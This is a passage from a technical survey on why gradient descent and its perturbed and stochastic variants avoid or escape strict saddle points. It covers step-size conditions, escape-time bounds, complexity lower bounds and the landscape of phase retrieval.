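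This argument works for any finite or countable number of saddles. But a sphere of saddles has uncountably many points, and an uncountable union of sets of zero volume can have positive volume. Panageas and Piliouras use the fact that the surface W contains every run that stays in B, including runs that converge to a different saddle inside B. One ball therefore accounts for all the saddles in it, and countably many balls can cover any set of saddles in n-dimensional space.

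### Larger steps and steeper functions

The Lipschitz condition fails for phase retrieval and matrix sensing because the curvature of a quartic polynomial grows without limit. Panageas and Piliouras show that if gradient descent never leaves an open convex set, L only has to bound the curvature inside that set. In the two-hollow example with η = 0.1, gradient descent that starts in the strip |y| < 1.8 stays there. The curvature in the strip is at most 8.72, so 1/L is about 0.115, which is larger than η, and the theorem applies.

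Some condition on the step size is still necessary, however. Musat and Boumal (2026), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, build a smooth function of two variables that equals ½(x₁² − x₂²) within distance 1 of the origin and ½(x₁² + x₂²) beyond distance 2. The origin is a strict saddle. With η = 1, a gradient step takes every point x beyond distance 2 to x − x = 0, which is the saddle. The origin still repels almost all nearby points, but the pull-back step of the proof fails because g maps a region of infinite area to a single point.

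This failure needs an unlucky step size. With η = 0.99 a distant point x moves to 0.01x, close to the saddle but not on it, and the run escapes. Musat and Boumal prove that for any twice continuously differentiable f, gradient descent avoids strict saddles for almost every constant η > 0, meaning that the exceptions have total length zero. They don't require a Lipschitz gradient or an upper limit on η.

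Their proof uses a criterion that Ponomarev published in 1987. Under a continuously differentiable map g, the preimage of every set of zero volume has zero volume if and only if Dg(x) is invertible for almost every x. For gradient descent with step size η, Dg(x) = I − η∇²f(x). For each fixed x, the determinant of this matrix is a polynomial in η of degree at most n that equals 1 at η = 0, so it vanishes for at most n values of η. The set of pairs (x, η) where the matrix is singular therefore has zero volume. By Fubini's theorem, for almost every η, the matrix is singular only on a set of x of zero volume. Near the saddles, the proof uses a 1977 version of the centre-stable manifold theorem that does not need Dg(x*) to be invertible.

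*Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points* (Schaeffer and McCalla, 2019) had earlier shown that gradient descent from a random start almost surely avoids strict saddles when η < 2/L. The proof had to assume that the points where some curvature equals 1/η have zero volume and include no saddle, a condition that is hard to check in practice.

The two-hollow function shows what pulling back does when g is not one-to-one. With η = 0.1, the map sends y to 1.1y − 0.1y³, which is zero at y = 0 and at y = ±√11 ≈ ±3.32. A start at (1, √11) lands on the line y = 0 after one step and then converges to the saddle. Starts with y ≈ ±4.32 land on the lines y = ±√11 and reach y = 0 one step later. Further such lines lie at |y| between 4.32 and √21 ≈ 4.58, and runs that start beyond √21 diverge. The exceptional starts therefore fill infinitely many lines, but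 the lines are countable, so their total area is zero.

With a very large step size, gradient descent avoids minima as well as saddles. Near a minimum with curvature λ, the factor 1 − ηλ is below −1 when η > 2/λ, so the iterates overshoot by more each time. Panageas and Piliouras use this to show that if the largest curvature at every local minimum exceeds some γ, gradient descent can converge to minima from almost every start only if η < 2/γ. Both minima of the two-hollow function have curvatures 1 and 2, so they also repel the iterates when η > 1.

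### Steps that change during the run

Users often do not know L, so they let the algorithm choose the step. Armijo backtracking, the standard method, starts from a trial step ᾱ and multiplies it by a factor τ below 1 until the resulting step η lowers f by at least rη‖∇f(x)‖², where r is a constant between 0 and 1. The proof above does not cover this method, because the accepted step depends on x and can change discontinuously with x.

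The jumps can occur right at the saddle, as they do for x₁² − x₂². With ᾱ = 1, τ = ½ and r = ½, the search accepts η = 1 where |x₁| ≤ √3|x₂| and η = ½ elsewhere. The boundary consists of two lines through the origin, so every neighbourhood of the saddle contains points with different steps. The map g is discontinuous across these lines, but the centre-stable manifold theorem requires a smooth map. One can also view the method as switching between the smooth maps with steps ᾱ, τᾱ, τ²ᾱ and so on. But the order of the switches depends on the starting point, and the available theorems require a sequence fixed in advance.

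Musat and Boumal change only where the search starts. It starts from ᾱ as usual when the gradient norm is at least a chosen threshold ε, and from the last accepted step otherwise. If a run converges to a saddle, the gradient norm eventually stays below ε, and from then on the step can no longer grow. It also cannot shrink forever, because near the saddle the search accepts any step below 2(1 − r)/L, where L is now a local bound on the curvature. The step therefore becomes constant after finitely many iterations.

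From that point on the method is ordinary gradient descent, and the old argument places the run on a surface of zero volume. The proof then pulls this surface back through the earlier steps to the start. The maps the search chose on the way are unknown, but there are only countably many candidates, and for almost every ᾱ, pulling a zero-volume set back through any of them gives another zero-volume set. The modified search therefore avoids strict saddles for any choice of τ, r and ε and almost every ᾱ. Musat and Boumal leave the question open for the unmodified search, whose step size might keep switching near a saddle.

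Step sizes that shrink on a schedule are harder to analyze. As ηₜ tends to zero, the map approaches the identity, and the factor 1 + ηₜ|λ| by which a saddle repels approaches 1, whereas the usual theorems need a factor that stays above 1 by a fixed margin. Panageas and colleagues treated schedules that shrink no faster than 1/t in *First-order methods almost always avoid saddle points: the case of vanishing step-sizes* (2019). Early versions claimed the result for saddles that are not isolated, but Panageas and colleagues have since confirmed that the proof does not cover them. Muşat and Boumal prove the result for these saddles in *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization* (2026), without requiring a Lipschitz gradient or limiting the size of the initial steps. Shrinking steps can still escape a saddle because the product of the factors 1 + ηₜ|λ| grows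 without limit if the step sizes have an infinite sum.

### Noisy gradients

Stochastic gradient descent replaces the gradient with an estimate from a few randomly chosen samples. The noise in this estimate can make the method avoid strict saddles, as the random start does above. Pemantle proved in 1990 that such methods avoid unstable points with probability 1, but his proof needs an invertible Hessian at the saddle, which rules out continuous families of saddles. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to smooth families of strict saddles, for step sizes proportional to 1/tᵖ with 0 < p ≤ 1. The theorem holds from any starting point, even one on the saddle, but the noise must be bounded and push in every direction. Specifically, there must be a fixed c > 0 such that the average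 of the positive part of ⟨noise, u⟩ exceeds c for every unit vector u.

Large models often violate this condition. With m samples and n parameters, the gradient errors span at most m − 1 dimensions, so if m ≤ n, some directions have no noise. *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of image models with more than ten million parameters trained on ImageNet, which has about a million training images. The noise can also vanish at a point where the model fits every sample perfectly, because every sample's gradient is zero there.

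Qiu and colleagues therefore return to the random starting point. They fix the whole sequence of random samples in advance, which makes the algorithm deterministic, and show that the set of starting points that get trapped near a saddle has zero volume. Because this holds for almost every sequence, the probability of converging to a strict saddle is zero. A sampled gradient is usually not zero at the saddle, so the individual update maps do not share the saddle as a fixed point. To handle this, they use a change of variables to remove the accumulated random drift, then apply an argument of the centre-stable kind. The result also covers random reshuffling, the common practice of using each data point once per pass, in a new random order.

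### What the theorem leaves out

None of these results bounds how long a run takes. A run that starts close to an exceptional line can linger near the saddle, and the next section covers how long.

The theorem also does not prove that the iterates converge. They may run off to infinity, as in Ahmadi and Hall's exponential example, or keep moving without approaching any single point. Convergence needs a separate argument, and for many objectives the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property provides one. The property holds near a critical point with value f* if there is an increasing concave function ψ such that ψ(f(x) − f*) has gradient norm at least 1 wherever f is above f*. For f(x) = x², ψ(s) = √s works because ψ(f(x)) = |x|. Josz and Ouyang show that while the iterates remain in such a neighbourhood with f above f*, the total length of their steps is at most ψ(f(x₀) − f*)/(1 − ηL/2). Because this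 bound is finite, iterates that always meet these conditions converge to a point.

Polynomials, including the objectives in phase retrieval and matrix sensing, have this property, and so do all functions that equal a convergent power series around each point. For such functions, Musat and Boumal show that their modified line search either converges or leaves every bounded region. They also show that, for almost every ᾱ and almost every start, any limit is a second-order stationary point, and so a global minimum if the landscape is benign.

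Degenerate saddles are a more serious gap, because they can attract a set of starts with positive volume. The function f(x) = x³ has a degenerate saddle at 0, and gradient descent sends x to x − 3ηx² = x(1 − 3ηx). If x lies between 0 and 1/(3η), each step moves it closer to 0 without making it negative, so the run converges to 0. With η = 0.1, this happens for every start from 0 to 3.33, so a start drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 has a one-in-two chance of ending at 0. Musat and Boumal use the same function to show that their line search does not avoid degenerate saddles either.

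On x³ − y³, gradient descent with step size η converges to the degenerate saddle at the origin from every start with x between 0 and 1/(3η) and y between −1/(3η) and 0, a square of positive area. The origin is also a degenerate saddle of x² − y⁴, but there it attracts only the nearby starts with y = 0. Whether a degenerate saddle attracts a set of positive area thus depends on the higher derivatives.

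*Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) gives conditions under which gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for very small steps, avoids a non-strict saddle. The conditions concern the lowest-degree terms of f around the saddle, viewed as a function of direction. If this function has only non-degenerate critical points and is negative at every local minimum, the set of starting points that converge to the saddle has zero volume. The function x³ − 3xy² meets these conditions. In polar coordinates it is r³cos 3θ, whose minima over θ all have the value −1, and only the three rays with cos 3θ = 1 lead to the origin. The function x³ − y³ does not meet them, because the direction (1, −1)/√2 is a local minimum over directions with the positive value 0.71. This direction points into the middle of the square of trapped starts.

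## How long the escape takes, with and without added noise

Near a strict saddle, each step of gradient descent multiplies the component along a downward eigenvector by 1 + η|λ|, where λ is the negative eigenvalue. A component that starts at u therefore reaches size 1, and the run leaves the saddle, after about

t = log(1/u) / log(1 + η|λ|)

steps. For x₁² − x₂² with η = ¼ the growth factor is 1.5, so a component of 10⁻⁶ needs 35 steps and one of 10⁻¹² needs 69.

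The curvature affects the escape time more than the starting point does. When η|λ| is small, log(1 + η|λ|) is close to η|λ|, so halving the curvature roughly doubles the escape time. In the eigenvector problem with M = diag(3, 1), the downward curvature at the saddles (0, ±1) is 2. With η = 1/(4.5λ₁), a component of 10⁻⁶ grows to size 1 in about 100 steps. With M = diag(3, 2.99), the downward curvature is 0.01, and the same growth takes about 18,700 steps.

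A random start rarely has a tiny component along the escape direction. If x₂ starts uniformly between −1 and 1 and grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, the chance that the wait exceeds t steps is 1.5⁻ᵗ. The average wait is three steps, and the chance of waiting more than 35 is below one in a million. High dimension lengthens the wait only slightly. A random vector of length 1 in n dimensions has a component of about 1/√n along any given direction, which adds a term proportional to log n to the wait, or about 18 steps for a million unknowns and a growth factor of 1.5. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) reports this pattern in a small neural network, whose weights first approach a saddle on an axis of symmetry and then have to leave it. In experiments with random starts, the time to leave the saddle grew about linearly with the logarithm of the input dimension, while the time from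 there to the global minimum hardly changed.

### A chain of saddles

Escape takes a long time if the component along the escape direction shrank earlier in the run. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Jin and colleagues, 2017) begins with an example in which a long slope leads down to the saddle of x₁² − x₂². With η = ¼, each step on the slope moves x₁ forward by 1 and halves x₂. A run that starts at distance R arrives with x₂ near 2⁻ᴿ and then needs about 1.7R steps to escape. Du and colleagues call this example unnatural because an exponentially long wait requires an exponentially distant start. Their main construction starts from an ordinary point and shrinks the component through a chain of saddles.

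Suppose that at the first saddle f curves down along x₁, with curvature −β, and up along x₂, with curvature α. When x₁ has grown to size 1, the run enters the neighbourhood of another saddle, where f curves up along x₁ and down along x₂. Let t₁ be the number of steps the run spends at the first saddle. During that time x₂ shrinks by the factor 1 − ηα at every step. At the next saddle it has to grow back, by 1 + ηβ per step. Since log(1 − ηα) ≤ −ηα and log(1 + ηβ) ≤ ηβ, growing back takes at least t₁α/β steps. The run therefore leaves the second saddle no earlier than step

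t₂ ≥ t₁(α + β)/β.

If there is a third saddle, x₃ has been shrinking for all t₂ steps, so t₃ is at least t₂(α + β)/β, and the same factor applies at each later saddle. For n saddles, the total number of steps grows at least like ((α + β)/β)ⁿ⁻¹.

With α = β = 2 and η = ¼, a component halves at each step while it shrinks, then grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step. A run that leaves the first saddle at step 10 leaves the second at step 27 and the third at step 73. The total number of steps grows by a factor of 2.71 at each saddle, more than the factor of 2 that the bound guarantees. Escaping ten saddles takes about 79,000 steps, and escaping twenty takes about 1.7 billion.

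To turn this into a theorem, Du and colleagues join the quadratic pieces smoothly with polynomials of degree at most five, which gives a tube containing n saddles and a single minimum at its end. They then reflect the tube in every coordinate axis, so that the 2ⁿ copies together cover the starting cube [−1, 1]ⁿ and the saddles lie in the interior. They extend the function to the whole space using a classical theorem of Whitney. The extension may create new critical points, but gradient descent never reaches them because it stays inside the copies.

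The resulting function's size, its gradient's Lipschitz constant L and its Hessian's Lipschitz constant ρ all grow at most polynomially with n. Yet gradient descent from a uniform start in the cube, with any step size η ≤ 1/L, stays at least a constant distance from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in n, with probability 1. The same holds with high probability for Gaussian starts, since most of their mass lies in some cube. The theorem that random starts avoid strict saddles still applies to this function, and gradient descent eventually reaches a minimum.

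Du and colleagues also ran plain gradient descent and a version that adds small random noise on the function, for up to 1,000 steps with n = 5 and up to 2,000 with n = 10. For each n they tried four ratios of upward to downward curvature, with η = 1/(2α). The noisy version was faster in every case. Under plain gradient descent, the plotted loss has one flat stretch for each saddle, and each stretch is longer than the last by a roughly constant factor. With noise, the number of steps per saddle stayed about constant.

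| Upward ÷ downward curvature | Guaranteed factor per saddle | Factor from the escape-time formula at this η | Approximate steps per saddle with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.1 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.5 | 12 |

Du and colleagues acknowledge that the minima in their construction lie outside the cube where the run starts. They argue that this is common in practice, because a high-dimensional Gaussian start concentrates in a thin shell that often doesn't contain the solution. They left open whether gradient descent can be this slow when a minimum lies inside the starting region, though they expected a similar construction to work. They also point to the matrix square root problem, where gradient descent from a reasonable random start stays away from all saddles. The exponential time requires a run to visit many saddles in sequence while the components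 it needs to escape later ones keep shrinking. This can happen even in a benign landscape, so a fast guarantee for plain gradient descent has to rely on the structure of the particular problem.

### Perturbed gradient descent

Added noise removes the memory of earlier shrinkage. If a small random kick at each saddle restores a component of 10⁻⁶, the run in the example above needs 35 steps per saddle, or 350 for ten saddles instead of 79,000. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, add such a kick only when the gradient is small and the last kick was some time ago. Jin and colleagues gave a simpler analysis in 2019, for this version:

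```
input: start x, step size η, noise radius r,
       waiting time T, tolerance ε
last ← 0
for t = 0, 1, 2, ...
    if ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε and t − last > T
        draw ξ uniformly from the ball of radius r
        x ← x − ηξ
        last ← t
    x ← x − η∇f(x)
```

The waiting time lets the component grow before the next kick. Another version skips the test and adds Gaussian noise of typical length r at every step. *Non-convex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) analyzes such a run started exactly on a saddle with curvatures 1 and −1. Each kick's effect shrinks by a factor of 1 − η per step along the upward direction and grows by a factor of 1 + η per step along the downward direction, so the earliest kicks eventually dominate and move the run away from the saddle.

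The noise in perturbed gradient descent is too weak to move a run out of a valley. Jin and colleagues compare the method with Langevin sampling, which adds enough noise to visit every region of the landscape, with lower regions visited more often. Perturbed gradient descent corresponds to Langevin sampling at a temperature proportional to 1/n, where visiting every region can take exponentially many steps. It can escape a saddle quickly, but if the landscape has spurious local minima, it may still end at one.

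### Why the noise almost never fails

The proof bounds the number of steps by how far f can fall. Let D = f(x₀) − f*, where f* is the global minimum value. With η = 1/L, a step from a point with gradient norm above ε lowers f by at least ε²/(2L), so a run can take at most 2LD/ε² such steps. The rest of the proof must show that f also falls at a comparable rate while the run is near a saddle.

Near a point where the gradient norm is at most ε and the Hessian has an eigenvalue below −√(ρε), the component along that eigenvalue's eigenvector grows by a factor of at least 1 + √(ρε)/L per step. Jin and colleagues choose the waiting time T = ιL/√(ρε), where ι is a constant times log(nLD/(ρεp)) and p is the accepted failure probability. Over T steps the component grows by a factor of at least 2^ι. They show that with high probability a kick followed by T steps lowers f by at least F/2, where F =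 √(ε³/ρ)/(50ι³). Dividing F by T gives a fall of ε²/(50ι⁴L) per step. Apart from constants and the logarithmic factor, this equals the fall per step where the gradient is large, so saddles barely change the total number of steps.

The argument for the fall of F/2 has two parts. The idea of the first is that a run must either improve or stay local. A gradient step of length s lowers f by at least s²/(2η), so a run that lowers f only a little can take only short steps. Summing over t steps with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

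distance travelled ≤ √(2ηt · (fall in f)).

If f falls by less than F in T steps, the iterates stay within S = √(ε/ρ)/(4ι) of the point where the noise was added. The Hessian changes by at most ρS within that distance, which is much smaller than √(ρε), so f is nearly quadratic there.

The second part compares two runs whose starting points in the noise ball differ only along the downward eigenvector. Suppose neither run lowers f by F. Both then stay within S of the centre for all T steps, while the gap between them grows by a factor of at least 2^ι, less an error that Jin and colleagues bound by half of that growth. If the starting gap is more than 4 · 2^−ι · S, the final gap is more than 2S, which is impossible for two points in a ball of radius S. So when the runs start that far apart, at least one of them lowers f by F.

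It follows that on every line parallel to the eigenvector, the starting points that get stuck fit within a stretch of length 4 · 2^−ι · S. The stuck region can have a complicated shape, but it is no larger than a slab of that thickness. Jin and colleagues compare it to a thin pancake inside the noise ball. The chance that a kick lands in it is at most

(L√n/√(ρε)) · ι² · 2^(8−ι).

The factor √n appears because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any given plane through its centre. Since ι is in the exponent, a small increase in ι makes up for a large increase in n. With L/√(ρε) = 100, a million unknowns and ι = 50, the chance is about 0.00006. With a trillion unknowns and ι = 60, it is about 0.00008, and the waiting time is only 20% longer.

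These constants are better suited to proofs than to practical use. At ι = 50, the theorem sets the noise radius to ε divided by 50 million, and the guaranteed decrease in function value per step near a saddle is about ε²/L divided by 300 million. *Escaping Saddle Points via Curvature-Calibrated Perturbations* (2025) gives a variant with a much larger noise radius, ⅛√(ε/ρ), and a waiting time of 8L/√(ρε) times a logarithm. The variant also checks the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian before starting an escape, which avoids unnecessary perturbations but requires extra computation.

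### How many steps in total

Perturbed gradient descent finds an ε-second-order stationary point in about LD/ε² steps, times powers of log n and of the logarithms of the other constants. Plain gradient descent needs LD/ε² steps to find a point with gradient norm at most ε, which may be a saddle. Earlier bounds for noisy methods grew much faster with the dimension, at least as n⁴ for the 2015 method of Ge and colleagues and as n³ for a later method by Levy that normalises the gradient. The theorem guarantees that after enough steps at least half of the iterates are ε-second-order stationary, but not that the last one is, so a user can pick one at random or test several.

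Stochastic gradients require more steps. If the gradient on each sample is itself Lipschitz, perturbed stochastic gradient descent needs about ε⁻⁴ steps, again up to logarithms, which matches the standard bound for reaching a point with a small gradient. Without that condition the bound becomes nε⁻⁴. The extra n comes from comparing two runs. When sample gradients are Lipschitz, two nearby runs that use the same samples receive almost the same gradient noise, so it nearly cancels in their difference. Otherwise it does not cancel, and the added noise has to match the gradient noise along the downward direction. Since added noise spreads evenly over n directions, its total length must grow like √n. To keep this noise from raising f, the step size must shrink in proportion to 1/n.

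As long as the batches are not too large, using batches of samples reduces the number of steps in proportion to the batch size, while the total number of gradients stays the same.

| Method | Information used | Order of steps as ε shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent (may stop at a saddle) | gradient | ε⁻² |
| Perturbed gradient descent | gradient | ε⁻² |
| Perturbed accelerated gradient descent | gradient | ε⁻¹·⁷⁵ |
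| Cubic regularisation | gradient and Hessian | ε⁻¹·⁵ |
| Perturbed stochastic gradient descent | sampled gradients, Lipschitz | ε⁻⁴ |
| Perturbed stochastic gradient descent | sampled gradients, not Lipschitz | nε⁻⁴ |
| Stochastic methods with variance reduction | sampled gradients, Lipschitz | ε⁻³ |

Accelerated gradient descent adds momentum, a fraction of the previous step, to each new step. Cubic regularisation minimises a quadratic model of f plus a cubic penalty on the distance moved. It takes the fewest steps, but each step uses a matrix with n² entries. Variance reduction corrects its sampled gradients with occasional larger batches. This requires nested loops, which Jin and colleagues doubt will be widely used in practice.

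On a benign landscape, the problem's strict-saddle constants determine how small the ε in the table has to be. Once the run is near a minimum, convergence can speed up. The 2017 paper shows that if f curves up in every direction around the minima, the remaining number of steps grows only like log(1/ε). The ε⁻² factor then applies only to the steps before that, with ε set by the landscape. For phase retrieval, the gradient threshold is of order 1/(n log m), so ε⁻² contributes a factor of n² log² m, which brings the dimension n back into the bound. Gradient descent on phase retrieval is actually much faster than this, as discussed in the section on its path from a random start.

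### Whether faster methods are possible

If f has only a Lipschitz gradient, no gradient-based method can beat ε⁻² in the worst case. The guarantees for saddles also assume a Lipschitz Hessian, which makes faster rates possible. The best gradient-only methods reach ε⁻⁷ᐟ⁴, the exponent listed as 1.75 in the table. According to *Continuized Nesterov Momentum Achieves the O(ε⁻⁷ᐟ⁴) Complexity in Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026), these methods find a second-order stationary point in on the order of ε⁻⁷ᐟ⁴ log(n/(pε)) gradient evaluations, where p is again the failure probability.

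For years the best lower bound was ε⁻¹²ᐟ⁷, slightly below the upper bound. *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Zhou, 2026) closed the gap by proving that deterministic methods using function values and gradients need on the order of ε⁻⁷ᐟ⁴ queries. The construction, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro helped find, is a chain, like the example of Du and colleagues. A method that starts at zero and moves only along directions that appeared in past gradients discovers the chain one link at a time, and the gradient stays larger than ε until the method reaches the end. In the construction behind the older bound, each link was one coordinate, so a single gradient query revealed it. Zhou replaces each coordinate with a block of coordinates that takes several queries to cross.

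The lower bound for deterministic methods does not cover the methods that escape saddles, because those use random noise. Zhou, Sugiyama and Suzuki (2026; a different Zhou), in *Finding Stationary Points under Higher-Order Smoothness*, extended it to randomised methods in high dimension. Both bounds are for finding a point with a small gradient. They also apply to finding an ε-second-order stationary point, because every such point has a small gradient. In high dimension, the accelerated methods therefore have the best possible dependence on ε, up to logarithmic factors.

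High dimension is essential here. For functions of two unknowns with a Lipschitz gradient, the same 2026 paper gives a randomised method that finds a point with a small gradient using about ε⁻⁴ᐟ³ gradients. The method encloses a region whose boundary guarantees that such a point lies inside, and then shrinks the region. The number of gradients it needs rises quickly with the number of unknowns, and with three unknowns it is again ε⁻².

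Other recent work changes the setting rather than the rate. The theorems above assume that one L and one ρ hold everywhere, which rules out quartic objectives. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (2025) instead bounds the derivatives in terms of the function value, so it can adapt the proof of the 2017 result using only the region where f is no higher than at the start. *Convergence Analysis of Noisy Distributed Gradient Descent for Non-convex Optimization* (2025) treats a network of computers that must agree on a solution, and its time bound has no exponential dependence on the dimension. *Hessian-guided Perturbed Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Escaping Saddle Points* (2025) replaces the vector x with a probability distribution. Like the pseudocode, it adds a perturbation, waits a fixed time and checks whether the objective has fallen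 by a set amount. Noise also helps methods that use second derivatives. *A practical randomized trust-region method to escape saddle points in high dimension* (2026) adds random perturbations to a trust-region method, which minimises a quadratic model of f within a limited radius. It bounds the escape time near any saddle whose Hessian eigenvalues all have absolute value at least some μ > 0.

### Whether sampling noise is enough

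Few people who train models with stochastic gradient descent add noise on purpose, because random sampling already makes the gradients noisy. This sampling noise helps at a saddle only if it has a component along the downward direction. In *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients*, Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2018) require noise only in that direction. Let v be the unit eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at x, and g the sampled gradient. Their condition is that the average of ⟨g, v⟩² stays above some ν > 0 at every x.

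Under this condition, gradient descent that replaces the artificial kick with a single stochastic gradient step finds a point with gradient norm at most ε in about ε⁻² steps. Its curvature guarantee, −√ρ·ε²ᐟ⁵, is slightly weaker than the −√(ρε) of perturbed gradient descent. Plain stochastic gradient descent with an occasional larger step also works, but its bound is ε⁻¹⁰ steps, and neither bound contains n.

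For one class of models Daneshmand and colleagues prove the condition for clearly negative curvature, and the proof is short. Let the loss on a sample a be φ(aᵀx), where ‖a‖ ≤ 1 and |φ″| ≤ c|φ′|, as holds for the sigmoid. The sampled gradient is φ′(aᵀx)a, and the Hessian is the average of φ″(aᵀx)aaᵀ. If v is a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue λ < 0, then

|λ| ≤ E[|φ″|(aᵀv)²] ≤ c E[|φ′||aᵀv|] ≤ c √(E[⟨g, v⟩²]),

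so the average of ⟨g, v⟩² is at least (λ/c)². The noise is strongest along the directions where f curves down most.

For neural networks the evidence is experimental. Daneshmand and colleagues trained small networks of varying width and depth on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. At 30 random settings of each network's weights, they measured the average of ⟨g, v⟩² with the gradients scaled to a common length. This average stayed about the same as the networks grew, whereas the matching figure for artificial noise spread evenly over all directions fell like 1/n. But random weights are not saddles, and the condition has to hold where a run would otherwise stop. Jin and colleagues note that in general ν scales like 1/n, in which case the bound for the method of Daneshmand and colleagues includes a factor of n⁴.

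The condition can also fail completely. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima*, study the loss ½sw² with a single unknown w, where s changes at random from step to step. Suppose s is 1 or −2 with equal probability. The average loss is −¼w², which has a maximum at w = 0, and gradient descent with η = 1 multiplies w by 1.5 per step, moving it away from the maximum. A stochastic step with the same η multiplies w by 1 − s, which is 0 or 3. After ten steps, w is exactly zero with probability 1,023/1,024 and stays there. In the remaining case it has grown 59,049-fold. The average of w is therefore 1.5¹⁰ times its starting value, even though almost every run is stuck at the maximum.

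The noise fails here because it is proportional to w and vanishes at the critical point. Noise added from outside would not vanish there, and neither would the noise that Mertikopoulos and colleagues assume. The example also violates Ge and colleagues' assumption that the noise stays bounded far from the saddle.

Ziyin and colleagues show that a run with constant step η converges to the maximum whenever the average of log|1 − ηs| is negative. In the example, this happens for η between ½ and about 1.28. For smaller η the run escapes, but more slowly than gradient descent. Other distributions of s make the escape arbitrarily slow at every η up to 1. If s is 1 or −1.1, the run takes about 12,000 steps to enlarge w a million-fold even with the best η in that range, while gradient descent with η = 1 takes fewer than 300.

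Ziyin and colleagues note that noise of this kind can arise in a deep network where all weights are zero. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) studies a class of saddles in neural networks that can attract stochastic gradient descent in this way, but not gradient descent with exact gradients. If a run with a large constant step size has stalled at such a point, the natural thing to try is a smaller step size, because the average gradient then outweighs the noise.

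## Phase retrieval: which loss functions and sample sizes leave no bad minima

Methods that escape saddles solve a problem only if its landscape is benign for the given m measurements. In phase retrieval, whether the landscape is benign depends on m and on how the loss treats the largest measurements.

### The landscape with unlimited measurements

Suppose the vectors aᵢ are Gaussian and the solution x* has length 1. The least-squares loss f(x) = (1/4m) Σᵢ ((aᵢᵀx)² − yᵢ)² is a polynomial of degree four in x, so researchers call it the quartic loss. For a Gaussian vector a, the average of (aᵀx)⁴ is 3‖x‖⁴ and the average of (aᵀx)²(aᵀx*)² is ‖x‖² + 2(xᵀx*)². The population loss is therefore

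F(x) = ¼(3‖x‖⁴ − 2‖x‖² − 4(xᵀx*)² + 3).

Its gradient is (3‖x‖² − 1)x − 2(xᵀx*)x*. If xᵀx* is not zero, the gradient can vanish only where x is a multiple of x*, and substituting x = cx* gives c² = 1. If xᵀx* is zero, the gradient vanishes where x = 0 or ‖x‖² = 1/3. The Hessian is 6xxᵀ − 2x*x*ᵀ + (3‖x‖² − 1)I, which also appears in *The Local Landscape of Phase Retrieval Under Limited Samples* (Liu, Wang and Wu, 2023).

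| Critical point | Loss | Curvature along x* | Curvature in other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| x* and −x* | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| any x perpendicular to x* with length 1/√3 | 2/3 | −2 | 2 along x, 0 elsewhere |
| origin | 3/4 | −3 | −1 |

With three unknowns, the saddles form a ring around the line through x* and −x*. With n unknowns, they form a sphere of dimension n − 2. At every saddle, the loss decreases in the directions of both solutions, so the population landscape is benign.

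### How many measurements preserve this shape

Sun, Qu and Wright proved in 2016 that the empirical loss also has a benign landscape, with high probability, if m is at least a constant times n log³ n. Their experiments suggested that n log n or even n would be enough. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved the n log n bound in *Nearly optimal bounds for the global geometric landscape of phase retrieval*. Their proof divides space into three overlapping regions and needs the log n factor in only one of them.

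The first region contains the points whose direction is far from that of ±x*. Let u = x/‖x‖, let σ be the cosine of the angle between x and x*, and define three averages over the measurements:

- A, the average of (aᵢᵀu)²(aᵢᵀx*)²;
- B, the average of (aᵢᵀu)⁴;
- C, the average of (aᵢᵀx*)⁴.

At a nonzero critical point the slope along x is zero, which gives ‖x‖² = A/B. The curvature along x* is 3‖x‖²A − C. Substituting for ‖x‖² turns this into (3A² − BC)/B. For the population loss, A = 1 + 2σ² and B = C = 3, so the curvature is negative when (1 + 2σ²)² < 3, which holds for |σ| below about 0.605. Every nonzero critical point at an angle of more than about 53° to the line through ±x* is therefore a strict saddle.

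With finitely many measurements, B can be far above 3. If u points along one of the measurement vectors, that measurement alone adds ‖aᵢ‖⁴/m, or about n²/m, to B, which is about 100 when n = 1,000 and m = 10,000. This is why Li and colleagues needed m of order n² to keep the empirical Hessian close to the population Hessian everywhere. But B has a minus sign in the formula for the curvature, so a large B only makes the saddle steeper. A grows much more slowly, by at most a small multiple of √B. B is also almost never much smaller than 3, because an average of nonnegative terms rarely falls far below its expected value. A constant multiple of n measurements is therefore enough in this region.

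In the second region, |σ| is at least 0.5 and x is at least a distance δ from both solutions. Cai and colleagues show that the gradient is never zero there, again with m of order n. So if m is a large enough multiple of n, any spurious minimum must lie within δ of a solution, and a smaller δ requires a larger multiple. In the third region, within δ of x* or −x*, they prove that f curves upwards in every direction, but this proof needs n log n measurements.

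### What one large measurement does near the solution

The empirical Hessian is

(1/m) Σᵢ (3(aᵢᵀx)² − yᵢ)aᵢaᵢᵀ.

Only the terms −yᵢ can make it negative. Let a₁ be the vector with the largest measurement, and let t = |a₁ᵀx*|, so that y₁ = t². Among m Gaussian measurements t² is about 2 log m. Start at x* and move along a₁ until a₁ᵀx = 0, which takes a distance of about t/√n. At this point the first measurement contributes −t²‖a₁‖²/m, or about −t²n/m, to the curvature along a₁. The other measurements together contribute about 2, the population value. The total is

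2 − t²n/m ≈ 2 − 2(n log m)/m,

which is negative when m is below about n log m. With n = 10,000 and m = 50,000, the largest t² is about 18. The curvature is then about −1.6 at a point only 0.04 from the solution.

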